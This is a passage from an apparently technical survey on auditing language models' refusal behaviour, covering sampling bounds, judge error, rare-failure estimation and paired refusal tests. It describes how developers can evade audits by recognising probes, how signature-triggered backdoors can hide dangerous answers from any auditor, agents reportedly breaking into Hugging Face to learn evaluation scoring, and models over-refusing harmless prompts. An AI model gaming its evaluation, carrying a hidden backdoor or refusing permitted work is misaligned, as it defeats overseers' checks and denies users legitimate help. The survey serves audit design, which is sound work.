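The formula does not depend on which requests the auditor chose or how the model answered them, so no strategy, adaptive or not, can beat random sampling with the same number of probes from each group. Covering 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8 out of a possible 2. Reaching $\varepsilon = 0.05$, which permits a range of 0.1, requires the shares covered in the two groups to average 95%. The possible requests to a language model are practically unlimited, so both shares are close to zero and the audit guarantees almost nothing about what a changed model might do.

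An auditor who doesn't know the candidate class is in the same position, since any rule could be the true one. This is the normal case for language models. The operator doesn't need to retrain the model in any special way, because a filter in front of it could store the audited requests and return the old answers while the model changes freely.

Godinot and colleagues weaken the assumption in two ways. They first analyse "dictionary" models, which memorise some number of answers and give a default answer to everything else. If the memory is large enough and the probes are few enough, carefully chosen probes do no better than a random sample with the right number from each group. They then consider models that can fit any audit set up to a certain size and still predict well elsewhere, as large neural networks often do. They reach a similar conclusion, provided that the model can also learn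 to tell the two groups apart, which it must do to refuse nearly all the unaudited requests in one group and answer nearly all those in the other.

They tested the idea on three tabular datasets with four types of model and 500 settings, auditing 10% of each dataset. More flexible models, meaning those better able to fit random labels, left a wider range of possible gaps. On two of the datasets, the range for the most flexible models was almost the maximum of 2. The most accurate models were usually less flexible, and on the two larger datasets they were easy to audit. An honest developer would probably choose one of these. A developer who wanted to evade the audit could choose a highly flexible model instead, and in most cases would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

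Godinot and colleagues argue from this that regulators need more than query access. Their result is a worst case because it counts every rule that fits the audited answers, including ones that no developer would have a reason to build. If an auditor could show that ordinary retraining changes refusals only in certain ways, there would be fewer candidate rules to consider and the guarantee would be stronger. No one in this literature has shown this for language models.

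### Approving updates in advance

Most developers change their models to improve them, without considering the audit. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) object that manipulation-proofness leaves too little room for such changes, because the audit fixes so many answers that the model can hardly change. This is true of some classes but not all. With the single English probe, for example, the developer could still choose from 128 rules.

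In their framework, the developer discloses the class of possible replacements, for example by saying that a neural network will replace a logistic regression. The auditor doesn't need to know the current model's class, and sees randomly drawn inputs with that model's decisions. In "weak" auditing, the auditor must find one replacement whose gap is as close as possible to the current model's. In "strong" auditing, the auditor must find all the replacements that preserve the gap, so that the developer could deploy any of them without a new audit.

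The number of samples needed for weak auditing depends on what Ajarra and Basu call the SP dimension, where SP stands for statistical parity, another name for demographic parity. It resembles the VC dimension, but it counts patterns of decisions as one if they produce the same gap between the groups. In their example, straight lines can label three points in all eight possible ways. Two of the points belong to one group and the third to the other, so the gap can only be $-1$, $-\tfrac12$, $0$, $\tfrac12$ or $1$. The eight patterns therefore count as five, and the SP dimension is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$, while the VC dimension is 3.

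They prove that weak auditing needs at least on the order of $\mathrm{SP}/\varepsilon^2$ samples, and that slightly more are enough when neither group is too small. Weak auditing is possible if and only if the SP dimension is finite, and no class with infinite VC dimension is auditable in either sense. The AISTATS version, *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates*, describes the same bounds.

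The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, but for flexible classes it is hardly smaller. For $s_0$ points from one group and $s_1$ from the other, Ajarra and Basu's formula counts $2^{s_0+s_1} + s_0 + s_1 - 2^{s_0} - 2^{s_1}$ patterns. With ten points from each group, that is 1,046,548 out of 1,048,576, so the formula gives 19.997 where the VC dimension would give 20, even though the gap between the groups can take only 21 values. The SP dimension is therefore little improvement on the VC dimension for anything as flexible as a language model, and Ajarra and Basu leave language models to future work.

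Their experiments used the same two datasets as Yan and Zhang's. With 1,000 samples, the error in the estimated gap was about 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on the student data, although the text describes the errors as consistently below 0.005.

Despite these limits, an auditor can still measure the new model's gap once it is running, and several hundred random probes are enough for any class. The theory matters when someone has to approve a change before seeing the new model's answers.

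### Secret probes

The developer in the Welsh example needed to know which 400 requests the auditor had sent. If the developer instead picks 400 of the 800 at random to refuse, each old probe has a 50% chance of getting a new answer, and repeating ten of them has a 99.9% chance of exposing the change.

Secrecy also helps against the cruder trick of giving the auditor different answers from the ones users get. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) consider an auditor who checks whether the answers look plausible as well as fair. The auditor has a set of models that an honest company might plausibly use. If the company knows this set, it can always pass by giving the answers of a fair model from the set. They assume that such a model exists, since otherwise the auditor could condemn the company without an audit. An auditor who relies on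 a public benchmark is exposed to this strategy.

Their remedy is for the auditor to keep a private set of labelled examples and flag the company if too many of its answers disagree with the labels. In their experiments, which used census records and photographs of celebrities, manipulation could still hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. More data solved the problem in only one of the four cases they plotted, predicting whether a person in a photograph is smiling. In the other three, some of the gap stayed hidden even with 5,000 audit examples. Honest models often get hard cases wrong, so the auditor has to tolerate many disagreements, and a dishonest company can hide its changes among them. Auditing refusals would be difficult for the same reason wherever the policy is vague, because an honest model would often disagree with the auditor's labels.

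Companies have used knowledge of a regulator's queries in practice. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found.

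They also calculate how little a company has to falsify. In an audit of 400 queries, half from each group, changing two answers is enough to hide an excess gap of 0.01. The auditor can look for such changes with canaries, which are queries whose true answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from using the service as an ordinary customer. If the company changes $m$ of $n$ answers and the auditor has $k$ canaries, the chance of catching at least one change is

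$$1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k,$$

where $q$ is the probability that the company fails to recognise a canary. With two changes in 400, five canaries and $q = 0.8$, the chance is only 2%.

Their protocol hides the audit inside a longer list. The company and the auditor agree on the list, and the company records its model's answers to all of it in a form it can't alter later. The auditor then reads a random selection of the answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up entries in a database without revealing which ones. The company never learns which answers the auditor read, so it has to make the whole list look fair. The table shows simulated audits in which a company tries to hide half of its gap and the auditor has 50 canaries.

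| Data and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, hidden audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The hidden audit roughly quadruples the number of changes for two reasons. The list is twice as long as the audit, and the simulated company removes its whole gap instead of half, in case the selection is unlucky. Only the second makes detection more likely, because a longer list also spreads the changes over more entries. A company willing to accept a roughly even chance of failing could remove half the gap across the list and would be no easier to catch than in an ordinary audit.

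The company also still knows the list. If it built special treatment of those requests into the model everyone uses, even the canaries would show nothing wrong. For a language model, an auditor can avoid sharing a list by sending realistic probes from ordinary accounts, as long as the company cannot pick them out of its traffic. The auditor may also need to protect the probes from the model under test. In August 2026, METR reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and found that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

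### Refreshing the probes

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that a one-time audit is limited in any case, because the company can change its model afterwards. Changes without notice appear to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 language model services from 10 providers over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services, and 34 of those changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to share details when the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes.

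That method relies on the service reporting probabilities for its next piece of text, and not every service does. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduces B3IT, which needs only the text. It searches for and monitors "border inputs", where a tiny change to the model can greatly alter how often the model gives each output. In tests, B3IT performed as well as methods that use more of the model's output, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

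An auditor could run a monitor like this continuously and repeat the refusal audit whenever it detects a change. The monitor can't replace the audit, because it reacts to changes that have nothing to do with refusals and could miss a filter that acts only on a few kinds of request. Each repeat should include some old probes and some new ones. If the model normally answers an old probe consistently, a different answer suggests that the model has changed. The estimate has to come from the new probes, because the company may have recorded the old ones. These new probes have to be a fresh random sample, so at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ each repeat again takes on the order of 400 new probes.

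## Variable answers and rare exceptions

A model's answers to the same probe may vary from one try to the next, so a new answer does not necessarily mean the model has changed. The exact theory does not account for this variation, so a single atypical response can eliminate the true rule.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to measure how often a model's answers to the same prompt varied. Each model received each prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls randomness in word choice). A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. The average was 24.9%, which falls to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal.

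Setting the temperature to 0, which turns off random sampling, made the models more consistent but not fully so. Qwen 2.5 produced identical text on all five tries for only 17.6% of the prompts, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware.

### Repeating a probe

Suppose the model refuses request $x$ with probability $B(x)$. The auditor sends it $n$ times in fresh conversations and goes with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the majority is on the wrong side of 50%:

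$$\Pr[\text{wrong side}] \le e^{-2n\left(B(x)-\frac12\right)^2}.$$

For an error of at most 5%, the auditor needs $n \ge \ln 20 / \bigl(2(B(x)-\tfrac12)^2\bigr)$, where $\ln 20$ is almost exactly 3.

| Refusal rate | Repeats that guarantee at most 5% error |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8 |
| 80% | 17 |
| 60% | 150 |
| 55% | 600 |
| 51% | about 15,000 |

The bound is conservative. An exact calculation gives about 65 repeats at 60% and a single probe at 95%. With either method, halving the distance to 50% roughly quadruples the number of repeats needed near the boundary.

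Larsen's figures for Llama 3.1 8B look more encouraging. At temperature 1, one try agreed with the majority of five tries for 90.3% of the prompts, and three tries agreed for 94.8%. But a majority of five is a weak standard, because it is wrong in 32% of cases for a request that the model refuses 60% of the time.

The requests nearest the boundary are the most useful ones in exact theory, but when answers vary, they also take the most repeats to classify. On the ladder of 1,023 requests, the auditor confirmed a cut at request 700 by checking requests 699 and 700. Suppose the refusal rate climbs by a tenth of a percentage point per rung, from 49.95% at request 699 to 50.05% at request 700. By the same bound, the auditor would need about six million repeats of each. Requests 600 and 800, with refusal rates of about 40% and 60%, need just 150 repeats each, but they show only that the cut is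 between them.

An auditor looking for an unknown cut has to accept a similar loss of precision. In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price (2023) study a row of coins sorted by their chance of landing heads. The task is to find where that chance crosses a target, to within $\varepsilon$. Earlier work showed that this takes on the order of $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ flips for $n$ coins, and Gretta and Price sharpen that result. For the ladder with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the earlier result gives on the order of 1,000 probes, compared with ten when every answer is reliable.

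Repeating a request doesn't help against errors that stay the same. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) considers "persistent" noise, in which a mislabeled example keeps its wrong label however often the learner asks. A judge that always misreads a certain kind of response produces errors like this. So does a model with its randomness turned off, if its one response isn't the kind it usually gives. The auditor then has to vary the request and assume the variants have the same refusal rate.

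### When the judge errs

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two numbers. For refusals, the sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and the specificity $q_0$ is the share of real answers that it labels as answers. If the true refusal rate is $\theta$, the judge reports on average

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

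A judge that is right 95% of the time on both refusals and non-refusals will measure a true refusal rate of 60% as 59%. This shrinks the distance to the 50% boundary from 10 points to 9 and raises the number of repeats needed from 150 to 185.

A judge that makes one kind of error more often than the other is a bigger problem. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, the judge reports a refusal rate of 50% when the true rate is one third. The auditor would put every request with a true refusal rate between a third and a half on the wrong side, and more repeats would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong classification.

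To correct for this, people have to label a sample of the responses, which adds some uncertainty, but skipping the correction can be worse. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses judges to compare pairs of models, and reports that uncorrected 90% confidence intervals never contained the true value when the judge's bias was substantial.

The labelled sample should come from the model under audit. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) finds that a judge's error rates can depend on the text it judges, so an auditor can't generally apply rates measured on one agent to another. In Larsen's data, for example, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave different labels to two character-for-character identical responses in 0.44% of such pairs from Llama and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5.

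### Three over n

Many audits are less concerned with wavering near the boundary than with rare failures far from it. Suppose an auditor sends $n$ randomly drawn requests and the model handles every one correctly. If its failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. This drops below 5% only when $pn$ exceeds $\ln 20 \approx 3$, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as

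$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation, where it gives an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in trials.

If 300 probes produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be just under 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million probes with no failures, and a service with a billion requests a day could still have nearly 1,000 failures daily at a rate just below that. Al Hasan and Biswas collected about 340,000 responses per model. Even if all of them had been random and free of failures, they would rule out only rates above about one in 113,000.

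This kind of audit does not need more requests when a model answers the same request differently on different tries. The failure rate is an average over both requests and tries, so the auditor can send each random request once.

If the judge catches only half the failures, the bound doubles to $6/n$. False alarms can also far outnumber real failures. With a specificity of 99%, a model that fails once in 10,000 requests appears to fail about once in 100. The correction formula helps little here. If people check 1,000 harmless responses and find ten false alarms, the judge's true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, a range far wider than the model's failure rate. It works better to have people read every response the judge flags, though this won't catch the failures the judge misses.

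A well-chosen test avoids the rule of three only if some assumption ties untested requests to tested ones. The four probes that confirmed the policy among the 256 feature lists relied on the assumption that the model's rule is a feature list. Without such an assumption, a model could pass all four probes and fail on everything else, so the test gives no limit on the failure rate, whereas a random sample of the same size still gives $3/n$.

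Probes could still work under a weaker assumption. If all traffic fell into 1,000 kinds of request and the model treated all requests of the same kind alike, 1,000 reliable probes, one for each kind, would show how it treats all the traffic. But the kinds might have to be very narrow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift the chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

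### Failures that no auditor can find

A dishonest developer could make exceptions even harder to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who pays someone else to train a yes/no classifier. The trainer keeps a secret key that lets its holder alter an input very slightly to get whichever verdict they want. Without the key, even someone who can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one has no practical way to find an input on which they differ.

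The construction uses digital signatures, a cryptographic method for proving who wrote a message. The backdoored classifier behaves normally unless one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, which only the key holder can produce. The proof assumes that functions exist that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, called one-way functions, as cryptographers widely believe. It also assumes that the auditor has limited computing time, since an auditor with no limit could try every input.

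For refusals, this means a model could follow the policy on every probe an auditor will ever send, yet answer any dangerous request that carries a signature. The rule of three would still correctly bound the average failure rate, which is tiny because signed requests are a negligible share of ordinary traffic. But that rate doesn't measure what the key holder can do.

Access to the model's parameters may not be enough either. Goldwasser and colleagues build a backdoor for one simple way of training a small network, and nobody can efficiently detect it even with the full network and its training data, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard to solve. They do not prove this for anything like a modern language model, and their signature construction is not designed to be hidden from someone who inspects the network.

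The theorems describe what a malicious developer could do, and there is no reason to expect accidental failures to be so well hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that an operator can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it, by averaging the classifier's outputs over copies of the input with random noise added. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor.

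### Estimating rare behaviour from small samples

When a failure rate is well below $1/n$, a sample of $n$ probes almost always contains no failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such a sample can't distinguish a rate of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. Several recent methods do better by adding information or assumptions.

**Extrapolating from the riskiest requests.** *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each request's probability of producing the behaviour, instead of recording a single yes or no, and then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities. Suppose 1% of requests have a probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and 0.1% have a probability of at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it shrinks by another third each time the fraction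 of requests becomes ten times smaller. The riskiest 0.01% would then have probabilities of at least about 1 in 460, and the riskiest 0.001% at least about 1 in 60.

One test of this method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts based on 900 requests predicted the highest probability among 90,000 requests to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all settings tested, the figure was 72%, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

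This method reduces the number of requests an auditor needs more than the number of probes. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues read the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model. When they instead sampled repeatedly, as an outside auditor would have to, they needed 100 to 500 responses per request. They also assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt.

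Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful response to a single request. They alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. For example, if the alteration makes a harmful response 100 times more likely, they count that response as one hundredth. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's parameters.

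They also show that checking a single response per request can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but with 10,000 tries per request, the model produced at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. Part of this may be judge error, because a judge with one false alarm per 10,000 responses would flag 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. The false alarm rate must be lower than that for at least one model, Olmo-3-7B, because only 17.9% of its requests were flagged.

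Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, change the requests instead, so they don't need the parameters. They wrote school maths problems as templates with slots for names and numbers, and found that failures cluster on a few values. For one model and template, 82% of the failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method first samples at random, then oversamples the values that appear in failures and corrects for the oversampling. It needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling in the best case, but less than four times fewer in another.

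The method adjusts its sampling only after a round that contains a failure, and Kim and colleagues excluded model-template pairs with too few failures. If the search misses a second cluster of failures, the estimate will usually be too low. An auditor could write refusal probes as templates in the same way, but these experiments don't show whether refusal failures cluster as tightly as arithmetic mistakes.

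In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate a small probability by breaking it into larger ones. The procedure might keep the most severe tenth of the model's first responses, generate new prompts whose responses are at least as severe, keep the most severe tenth of those, and repeat. After three rounds, it has reached behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often models produced extremely long responses.

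The procedure uses length, a graded measure, so it can always determine which direction is an increase. An auditor working with the labels "refused" and "answered" would need a graded measure too, such as the probability of refusal, which requires repeating each prompt to estimate. The probabilities also apply only to an artificial distribution of prompts built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

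**Replaying real conversations.** Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had an unreleased model write the next response in past ChatGPT conversations, then compared its rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The predicted rates tracked the actual rates closely over three releases, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, though, the predictions were no better overall than assuming the rates would be the same as the previous model's.

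Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. They then found a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, so the forecast was 21 times too low, their worst for the model. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live service, and little came from changes in what users asked.

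With about 700,000 conversations, they could expect to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least one response in 35,000. The rule of three alone would give a threshold of one in 233,000. Theirs is higher because they assumed that an audit needs ten examples to recognise a problem nobody defined in advance, and they allowed for up to ten such problems. They acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

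Outside auditors can try a version of this with public data. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

Finding realistic examples of a rare behaviour also remains difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods for generating them, and none was both efficient and faithful to what the model would normally produce, even for behaviours as simple as a pattern in the text.

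### Average-case and worst-case claims

"This model refuses fewer than 2% of harmless homework questions" is an average-case claim. Probes drawn at random from the relevant traffic can support it without any assumption about the model's rule, as long as the judge is accurate enough.

A guarantee of failure-free operation also concerns an average, but it is harder to meet. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of no failure in the next $n$ tasks from a stated pattern of use. An auditor who has run 300 probes without a failure can't exclude a failure rate just under 1%, and at that rate the next 300 requests have only about a 5% chance of all succeeding. The definition treats tasks as independent, so it doesn't cover agents whose earlier actions affect later ones.

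The forecasts by Jones and colleagues concern the riskiest request among a certain number of random draws, so they are not worst-case results. A worst-case claim, such as "Nobody can get this model to explain how to make a nerve agent", covers any request a person might choose. A directed search can refute that claim with one example, but no number of probes that find no failure can establish it without an assumption that covers the untested requests.

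An attacker can also ask again. A request that the model refuses 95% of the time is well inside the refusal boundary, but an attacker who tries it 14 times has a better than even chance of getting an answer. Larsen estimated that the median number of tries before a model complied was two, but this covers only cases in which it complied within 20 tries, so it leaves out the requests that would take longest. To support a claim about determined attackers, the auditor has to show that the chance of compliance is close to zero, not just that the model refuses most of the time.

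## Pairs of requests on either side of the boundary

In practice, people who test refusals usually write minimal pairs, like the three that make up the four-probe test, rather than starting from a list of candidate rules. The auditor in that example knew the eight features and could calculate which pairs to send, but anyone writing pairs for a real model has to guess which features matter.

### What a pair rules out

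To make a pair, the writer picks a feature the policy depends on, writes a request the model should refuse because of it, and changes only what is needed to remove that feature. For example, "How to poison people with phosphine" becomes "How to poison rats with phosphine". If a model's response doesn't depend on whether the target is people, it treats both requests the same way and gets one wrong.

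Even without a candidate class, if the model refuses the request about people and answers the one about rats, the auditor can reject every rule that ignores the difference between them, including "always refuse" and "never refuse". With a candidate class, the auditor can conclude more, since only four of the 256 feature lists fit both responses. All four include "use on people", and they differ only in whether they include "names a dangerous agent" and "asks for actionable steps". Two more pairs, one for each of those two features, leave the policy as the only candidate.

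The edit that turns one request in a pair into the other has to be small. The four-probe test pairs the poisoning request with "How to fumigate a silo with phosphine", which changes the verb as well as the target. A model that refuses anything containing the word "poison" would handle that pair correctly, but it would wrongly refuse the question about rats.

Both halves need scoring. If a pair counts only when both are right, a model that refuses at random with probability $p$ succeeds on a share $p(1-p)$ of pairs, which is never more than a quarter. Studies often report only an average for each side, but the averages still limit what happened within pairs. If a model refuses a share $a$ of the harmful halves and a share $b$ of the benign halves, then

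$$a - b \;\le\; \text{share of pairs handled correctly} \;\le\; \min(a,\, 1-b).$$

### From contrast sets to refusal tests

The practice comes from natural language processing, where models often did well on tests for the wrong reasons. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appeared in examples where the second sentence followed from the first, so a model could raise its score by treating those words as a sign that it didn't.

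Gardner and colleagues propose contrast sets as a remedy. To build one, a dataset's creators take one of its test examples and make small edits that usually change the correct answer, such as turning a negative film review into a positive one while keeping most of its wording. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every example in the set right. Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets and found that models did worse on them than on the original tests, by up to 25%. For many of the datasets, about a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 examples.

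Gardner and colleagues recommend writing the edits without looking at a model's answers, since the examples otherwise become biased towards that model's weaknesses. They also warn that a contrast set can reveal errors in a model's boundary near an example but can't confirm that the boundary is right there, because nobody can write out every nearby example.

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to refusals. They wrote 250 harmless prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, in ten types such as figures of speech and questions about video games. They then made small edits to these to produce 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, a prompt about killing a Python process became one about killing a person. Most unsafe prompts match one harmless prompt, but those about discrimination and privacy match two each.

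Röttger and colleagues read the responses themselves and separated full refusals from partial ones. The table gives the full refusals. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request.

| Model | Refuses harmless prompts | Refuses unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
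| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

If XSTest had only its harmless prompts, Mistral without a system prompt would rank first, although it gave some users recipes for illegal drugs. Llama 2 with its original system prompt would rank first on the unsafe prompts alone, although it refused 24 of the 25 questions that mention violence or crime in a safe context such as a game. GPT-4 has the best balance but ranks first on neither set. Later studies still often use only half of XSTest. López-Ávila and colleagues, for instance, scored only the harmless prompts.

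XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama-3-70b answers nearly all of XSTest's harmless prompts properly. They generated a much larger collection automatically. A model with few safety restrictions wrote toxic prompts and rewrote each one into five prompts that were supposed to be harmless but likely to trigger refusals. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. The collection contains 80,000 harmless prompts, including a "hard" subset of about 1,000 that several leading models refused, and 600 toxic prompts.

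OR-Bench therefore covers both sides of the boundary, but not in matched pairs, so a difference in refusal rates could come from the topic or style of the prompts as well as from harm. Automatic labelling may also let toxic prompts through. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote may be toxic, which would be about 1,400 of the 80,000, more than the hard subset contains. Selecting prompts that models refused tends to pick up these mislabelled ones, because well-behaved models refuse toxic prompts.

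Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing the hard harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relationship between errors on toxic prompts and errors on harmless ones in their 21 models. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because Al Hasan and Biswas counted an error on a toxic prompt only when the response was unsafe, and a model can respond safely without refusing.

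### Refusing propaganda but answering questions about politics

The most detailed use of pairs so far concerns a policy narrower than "refuse harmful requests". López-Ávila and colleagues wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion while still answering factual questions about politics. Before training, the model refused 9.47% of 6,000 requests that it should refuse under the policy. They trained it on about 40,000 such requests, each matched with a refusal the model had written when instructed to refuse. After four passes, the model refused 84.75%.

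This configuration, which López-Ávila and colleagues describe as "a blunt refusal machine", refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2%. An auditor who sent only those 6,000 requests would miss this and call the training a success.

XSTest isn't about politics, so a separate set of 1,539 pairs, kept out of training, tests whether the model distinguishes propaganda from civics. For each pair, a language model took a political prompt and wrote two requests on the same subject, one asking for facts or explanation and the other for persuasion or incitement. In one pair, the benign request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the force's enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation.

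In a separate experiment, they also tested whether pairs could improve the training. They added 4,986 benign halves from other pairs to the training data and penalised the model for drifting from its original responses to them. The table compares both models from this experiment with the earlier recipe after twelve passes (averaged over two runs). The last column applies the bounds given above.

| Training | Refuses harmful halves | Refuses benign halves | Pairs handled correctly |
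|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier recipe, twelve passes | 95.6% | 63.6% | 32–36% |
| Separate experiment, without benign halves | 91.88% | 32.94% | 59–67% |
| Separate experiment, with benign halves | 87.72% | 4.16% | 84–88% |

A test that used only the harmful halves would rank these models in the reverse order. The model that would look safest on that test separates propaganda from factual questions in only about a third of the pairs. In the separate experiment, adding the benign halves reduced wrong refusals from 507 to 64, but the model answered 64 more of the requests it should refuse. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage those 64 extra answers could do, which the percentages don't measure.

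The improvement was confined to requests like the ones in the pairs. In another comparison, adding benign halves cut Qwen3-8B's refusals of the held-out benign halves from 53.0% to 4.6%, but its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts stayed at 13.2%. For a version of DeepSeek-R1, refusals fell from 82.0% to 28.7% on the benign halves but rose from 18.0% to 19.2% on XSTest. A model that passes a set of political pairs may therefore still refuse harmless questions on other subjects that sound dangerous.

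The pairs may also differ in more than intent. In both example pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues print, the benign half is a question and the harmful half is a command, such as one to write "a compelling argument". A model that answered all questions and refused all commands would handle both pairs correctly. An auditor could check for this with a command that the model should obey, such as "Write a neutral summary of the 2020 refugee policy". XSTest avoids the problem because all its prompts are questions.

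The training and held-out pairs come from the same generator, so patterns like this could appear in both. Contrast sets are supposed to expose this kind of gap.

### Two requests that are hard to pair

Some policies leave it unclear what the other half of a pair should be. Cui and colleagues repeat an example from OpenAI in which a small shop owner asks about popular shoplifting methods to look out for. A model should answer this. The natural harmful half is the same question from someone who wants to shoplift, but a good answer to either would contain much the same list. Whoever writes the policy has to decide whether a refusal should depend on the stated purpose, how detailed the instructions would be, or both.

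| Request | Refuse for bad purpose | Refuse for detail | Refuse only for both | Refuse for either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop owner, general methods | answer | answer | answer | answer |
| Shop owner, step-by-step instructions | answer | refuse | answer | refuse |
| Would-be thief, general methods | refuse | answer | answer | refuse |
| Would-be thief, step-by-step instructions | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

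The two requests in the middle rows are harder to judge, but they are enough to identify which of the four rules a model follows, because no two rules give the same pair of verdicts on them. The shop owner's general question and the thief's request for instructions are the clearest cases, but they differ in two features, and a model following any of the four rules would pass. A model might also answer the would-be thief with advice on how shops prevent theft, so the judge needs an instruction on whether that counts as a refusal.

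In other cases, the harm depends entirely on who is asking. A request for help finding a woman's current home address could come from a process server who has to deliver court papers to her, or from a former partner whom a court has ordered to stay away. Both can use the same wording, so a model that sees only the text can't tell them apart, even if the request includes a reason, because the former partner can give the same reason as the process server.

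A policy for such requests has to depend on what share of the people who send that text mean harm. If a harmful use does 500 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good, answering makes sense only when fewer than about one sender in 500 means harm. That share can change once people learn which explanation works. It also depends on the deployment, so a model that a law firm gives only to its own staff could reasonably answer a request that a public chatbot should refuse.

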